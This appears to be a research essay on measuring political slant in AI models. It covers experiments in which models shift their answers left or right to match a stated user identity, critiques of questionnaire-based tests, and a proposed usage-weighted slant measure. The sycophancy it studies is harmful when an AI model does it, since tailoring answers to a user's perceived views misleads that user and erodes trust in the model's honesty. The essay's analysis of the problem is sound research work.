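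They then repeated those 500 questions and the two shorter questionnaires with a sentence in front: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to the Democrats' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between 14 and 43 percent. On the Political Compass Test, every model except GPT-4o moved to the right of the midpoint. When the asker was a progressive Democrat instead, the share of answers closer to the Democrats' rose to between 85 and 93 percent. By the researchers' main measure, answers moved about eight times as far right for the conservative as they moved left for the progressive. The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses.

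This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to believe or want. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that it also affects the ordinary test, in which the asker gives no identity. For the 30 most divisive questions, they had the models guess which answer the asker wanted before giving their own. When the asker gave no identity, the models guessed the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time and the Republican one 11 percent. The Democratic share was 87 percent for the progressive asker and 19 percent for the conservative one. When the models described the unidentified asker, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

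Survey researchers call the human version of this an interviewer effect. Barbara Anderson, Brian Silver and Paul Abramson (1988) found that Black Americans expressed more warmth towards white people when the interviewer was white. Researchers can measure such effects by assigning interviewers at random and comparing the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend a similar test for models, varying the asker's identity and reporting how the score changes.

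The parallel is incomplete because survey respondents also vote in secret and talk to their friends outside the interview, so it makes sense to ask how far an interviewer distorted the opinion they already had. A model writes only in response to a prompt, and every prompt contains some clue about who wrote it. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that they can't identify a fully neutral prompt, so there is no undistorted answer to compare the others with.

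### How much of the lean is sycophancy?

The experiment shows that models adapt to a stated identity. It is much weaker evidence that the default lean comes from adapting to an imagined researcher, and Törnberg and Schimmel themselves describe the lean as real.

If the lean were mainly a response to researchers, it should shrink when someone else asks. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this with an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework and a retiree as the asker. On average, the ordinary American and the retiree moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as the conservative Republican did. The student made practically no difference. The models therefore still leaned left when the asker gave no sign of being an academic or a Democrat.

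The models' descriptions of the asker don't fit the theory very well either. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed the unidentified asker at 3.9 on average, almost in the middle. A model may name the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants because it rates that answer as correct and predicts that a researcher would want the correct answer. A model's stated reasons are also unreliable evidence of what produced its answer, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge.

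The conservative cue changed more answers than the progressive cue partly because more answers could move in that direction. Suppose a model's answers are closer to the Democrats' on 74 of 100 questions, the midpoint of the range in the experiment. A progressive asker can move at most 26 more answers to the Democratic side, while a conservative asker can move up to 74 away from it. Using the midpoints of the other two ranges, the progressive asker moved 15 answers and the conservative asker moved 45. Both figures are about 60 percent of the maximum, so by this rough calculation the models adapted about equally to both askers.

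The figure of one eighth comes from a different measure, the distance between a model's answer and the answers of each party's supporters. This measure also limits movement to the left. If 70 percent of Democrats answer yes to a question, a model that answers yes is 0.3 away from them and can't get any closer with a single answer. The average shift to the left was also too small to measure precisely: 0.010 when the researchers used one answer per question, but zero when they averaged four. These two problems make the size of the difference uncertain, though its direction is clear.

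Törnberg and Schimmel also report that models with a stronger default lean moved further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80, which they interpret as a sign of accommodation. With only six models, though, the 95 percent range for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.98.

Part of the correlation may also be arithmetical, because the shift is the conservative-asker score minus the default score. Suppose two models start 30 and 20 points to the left of centre, and both end up 25 points to the right. Their shifts are 55 and 45 points, so the model that started further left moved further because both finished in the same place. Even if the default and conservative-asker scores were unrelated but varied equally between models, the lean and the shift would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The result still counts against the idea that every model has a fixed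 position to which a conservative asker adds the same amount, since that would give a correlation of zero.

Another problem is that a model could treat the cue "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican rather than as a description of the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel think this probably contributes to the effect but doesn't explain all of it. They also tried "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation", a conservative think tank, which is much harder to read as an instruction. This cue moved answers in the same direction but less far.

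Other experiments confirm that models adapt to a user's stated ideology, but not that they adapt mainly to the right. *Framing the Narrative* put short biographies of invented users before election-survey questions. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, with the other models in between. Race, gender, age and education made little difference. The study also tested politically loaded terms and premises instead of biographies. Those favouring the generally more liberal side moved answers by 0.74 points on average and those favouring the other side by 0.23, so cues from the left can have the larger effect.

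In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on invented news events. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the two most responsive models moved up to 9 points to the right for right-leaning users and 7 points to the left for left-leaning ones. The researchers told the models they were writing for a user with a particular background, which may have encouraged them to tailor their comments. Even so, the result suggests that the small effect of the progressive asker in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment doesn't hold generally.

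Fu and colleagues also found that adapting to a user's identity differs from adapting to a user's opinion. Kimi K2.5 was among the models that responded most to identity, but it tended to move away from the opinions users expressed. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-wing position, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right, toward the stereotype of the user and away from what the user had written.

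A language model may agree with users about as often as people agreed with each other in the conversations it learned from. A comment on *Evaluating Llama 3 for political sycophancy*, another LessWrong post, offers this as a simpler explanation of sycophancy than the model trying to please. For measuring slant, the direction in which answers shift matters more than the cause. *Poli-Bias* (2026) varies the user's nationality and scores each pair of answers +1 if the answer moves towards the user's country, −1 if it moves away and 0 otherwise. The average separates sycophancy from differences that have no consistent direction.

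### Do questionnaire scores predict anything else?

A questionnaire would still be useful if its scores predicted slant in ordinary tasks, whether or not they reflected a model's beliefs. The scores could correctly predict that models in general lean left, or which models lean furthest.

Reasonable evidence suggests that the general lean appears elsewhere. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado had models write policy recommendations for the UK, and more than 80 percent of the recommendations were left-leaning. Rozado's comparison with the language of Congress and the writing requests in *IssueBench* also suggested a left lean. The lean isn't universal, since Barmettler found that most models agreed most closely with a centre party on Swiss referendums.

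The evidence that questionnaires can rank models is much weaker. Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models judge the political leaning of 1,063 news articles, then tested whether the models' questionnaire scores predicted their errors. A model's economic score was almost unrelated to its errors on right-leaning articles. Models that scored as more culturally progressive had a somewhat smaller gap between their errors on far-right and far-left articles, but this could easily have been chance.

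That doesn't prove there is no relationship. Nearly all the models were on the libertarian left, and it is hard to show that a score predicts behaviour when most of the scores are similar. Barmettler had the same difficulty. On the main political axis of the Swiss questionnaire, the 66 models varied less than members of parliament did within four of the six parties. A better test would include models that developers had trained to lean in different directions.

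Labelling news is also an odd test of slant. The models on average judged centrist articles to be slightly left-wing, whereas one might expect a left-leaning reader to see them as right-wing. A model could make that mistake without treating users on either side worse.

Scores from multiple-choice questions predict open answers somewhat better. For the seven open-weight models in *Framing the Narrative*, scores from the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 71 percent of cases. Multiple-choice questions are therefore useful for quick screening, but their scores explain only about a third of the variation in scores from open answers. Questionnaires can also exaggerate a lean. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compared the Political Compass Test with a measure based on political science theory, using 88,110 responses from 11 models, and found that the test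 overstated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5.

### Weighting slant by use

If a model's slant depends on the question and the user, one solution is to measure the average slant of the answers it actually gives. For each combination of question and user, a researcher would estimate the slant of the model's answers and multiply it by that combination's share of the model's political conversations:

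usage-weighted slant = Σ (share of conversations × average slant).

Suppose two companies build products on the same model. One is a general assistant and the other answers questions on a conservative news site. Slant runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and the figures are invented:

| What the user reveals | Average slant | Share on the general assistant | Share on the news site |
|---|---|---|---|
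| No political views | −0.20 | 70% | 25% |
| Liberal views | −0.40 | 20% | 5% |
| Conservative views | +0.30 | 10% | 70% |

For the general assistant, the usage-weighted slant is 0.70 × (−0.20) + 0.20 × (−0.40) + 0.10 × 0.30 = −0.19. For the news site, it is 0.25 × (−0.20) + 0.05 × (−0.40) + 0.70 × 0.30 = +0.14. A test that revealed nothing about the user would give −0.20 for both products, which is close to the weighted figure for the assistant but has the wrong sign for the news site.

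The average can also hide slant. If a product had three liberal users for every four conservative ones and nobody else, its average slant would be zero, even though both groups got answers that leaned toward their own views. Researchers should therefore report the slant for each group as well.

Calculating the shares would take a random sample of a product's real conversations. For each one, researchers would need to know:

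- the topic
- the kind of help the user wanted
- what the model could infer about the user, including from earlier conversations
- the language, and the version and settings of the model.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) sorts political prompts by topic, by the user's stance and by whether the user wants information, an exchange of opinions or help with writing. Recording only party labels would miss a lot, because in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT gave different answers to users who had made statements about political issues but never named a party.

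The shares also have to be for each combination of question and user, because different people ask about different things. If conservatives mostly ask about immigration and liberals mostly ask about the climate, multiplying each group's share of users by each topic's share of questions would give too much weight to conservatives asking about the climate.

Existing datasets supply only part of this. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) adapts *IssueBench* to the 2026 Swedish election, so its prompts resemble real requests. But realistic wording doesn't show how often Swedes ask about each issue or what they tell the model about themselves. Long conversations are another gap. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* calls political orientation tests an "imperfect proxy" and says its own design couldn't fully capture chatbots' behavior over a long exchange.

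Developers have the conversations, but users may not want outsiders to read their political views. A developer could instead publish the share of each combination, leaving out very small groups. Independent researchers could then write matching prompts and score the answers, but they would have to trust the developer's count or have an auditor check it.

Usage-weighted slant depends on a model's users as well as the model, so it can change when only the users change. To compare two models fairly, researchers could apply the same usage shares to both, much as demographers apply one age structure to two countries before comparing their death rates. They would also have to decide whether to count people or conversations. If they counted conversations, one campaign worker who generates a thousand leaflets could count as much as a thousand people who each ask one question.
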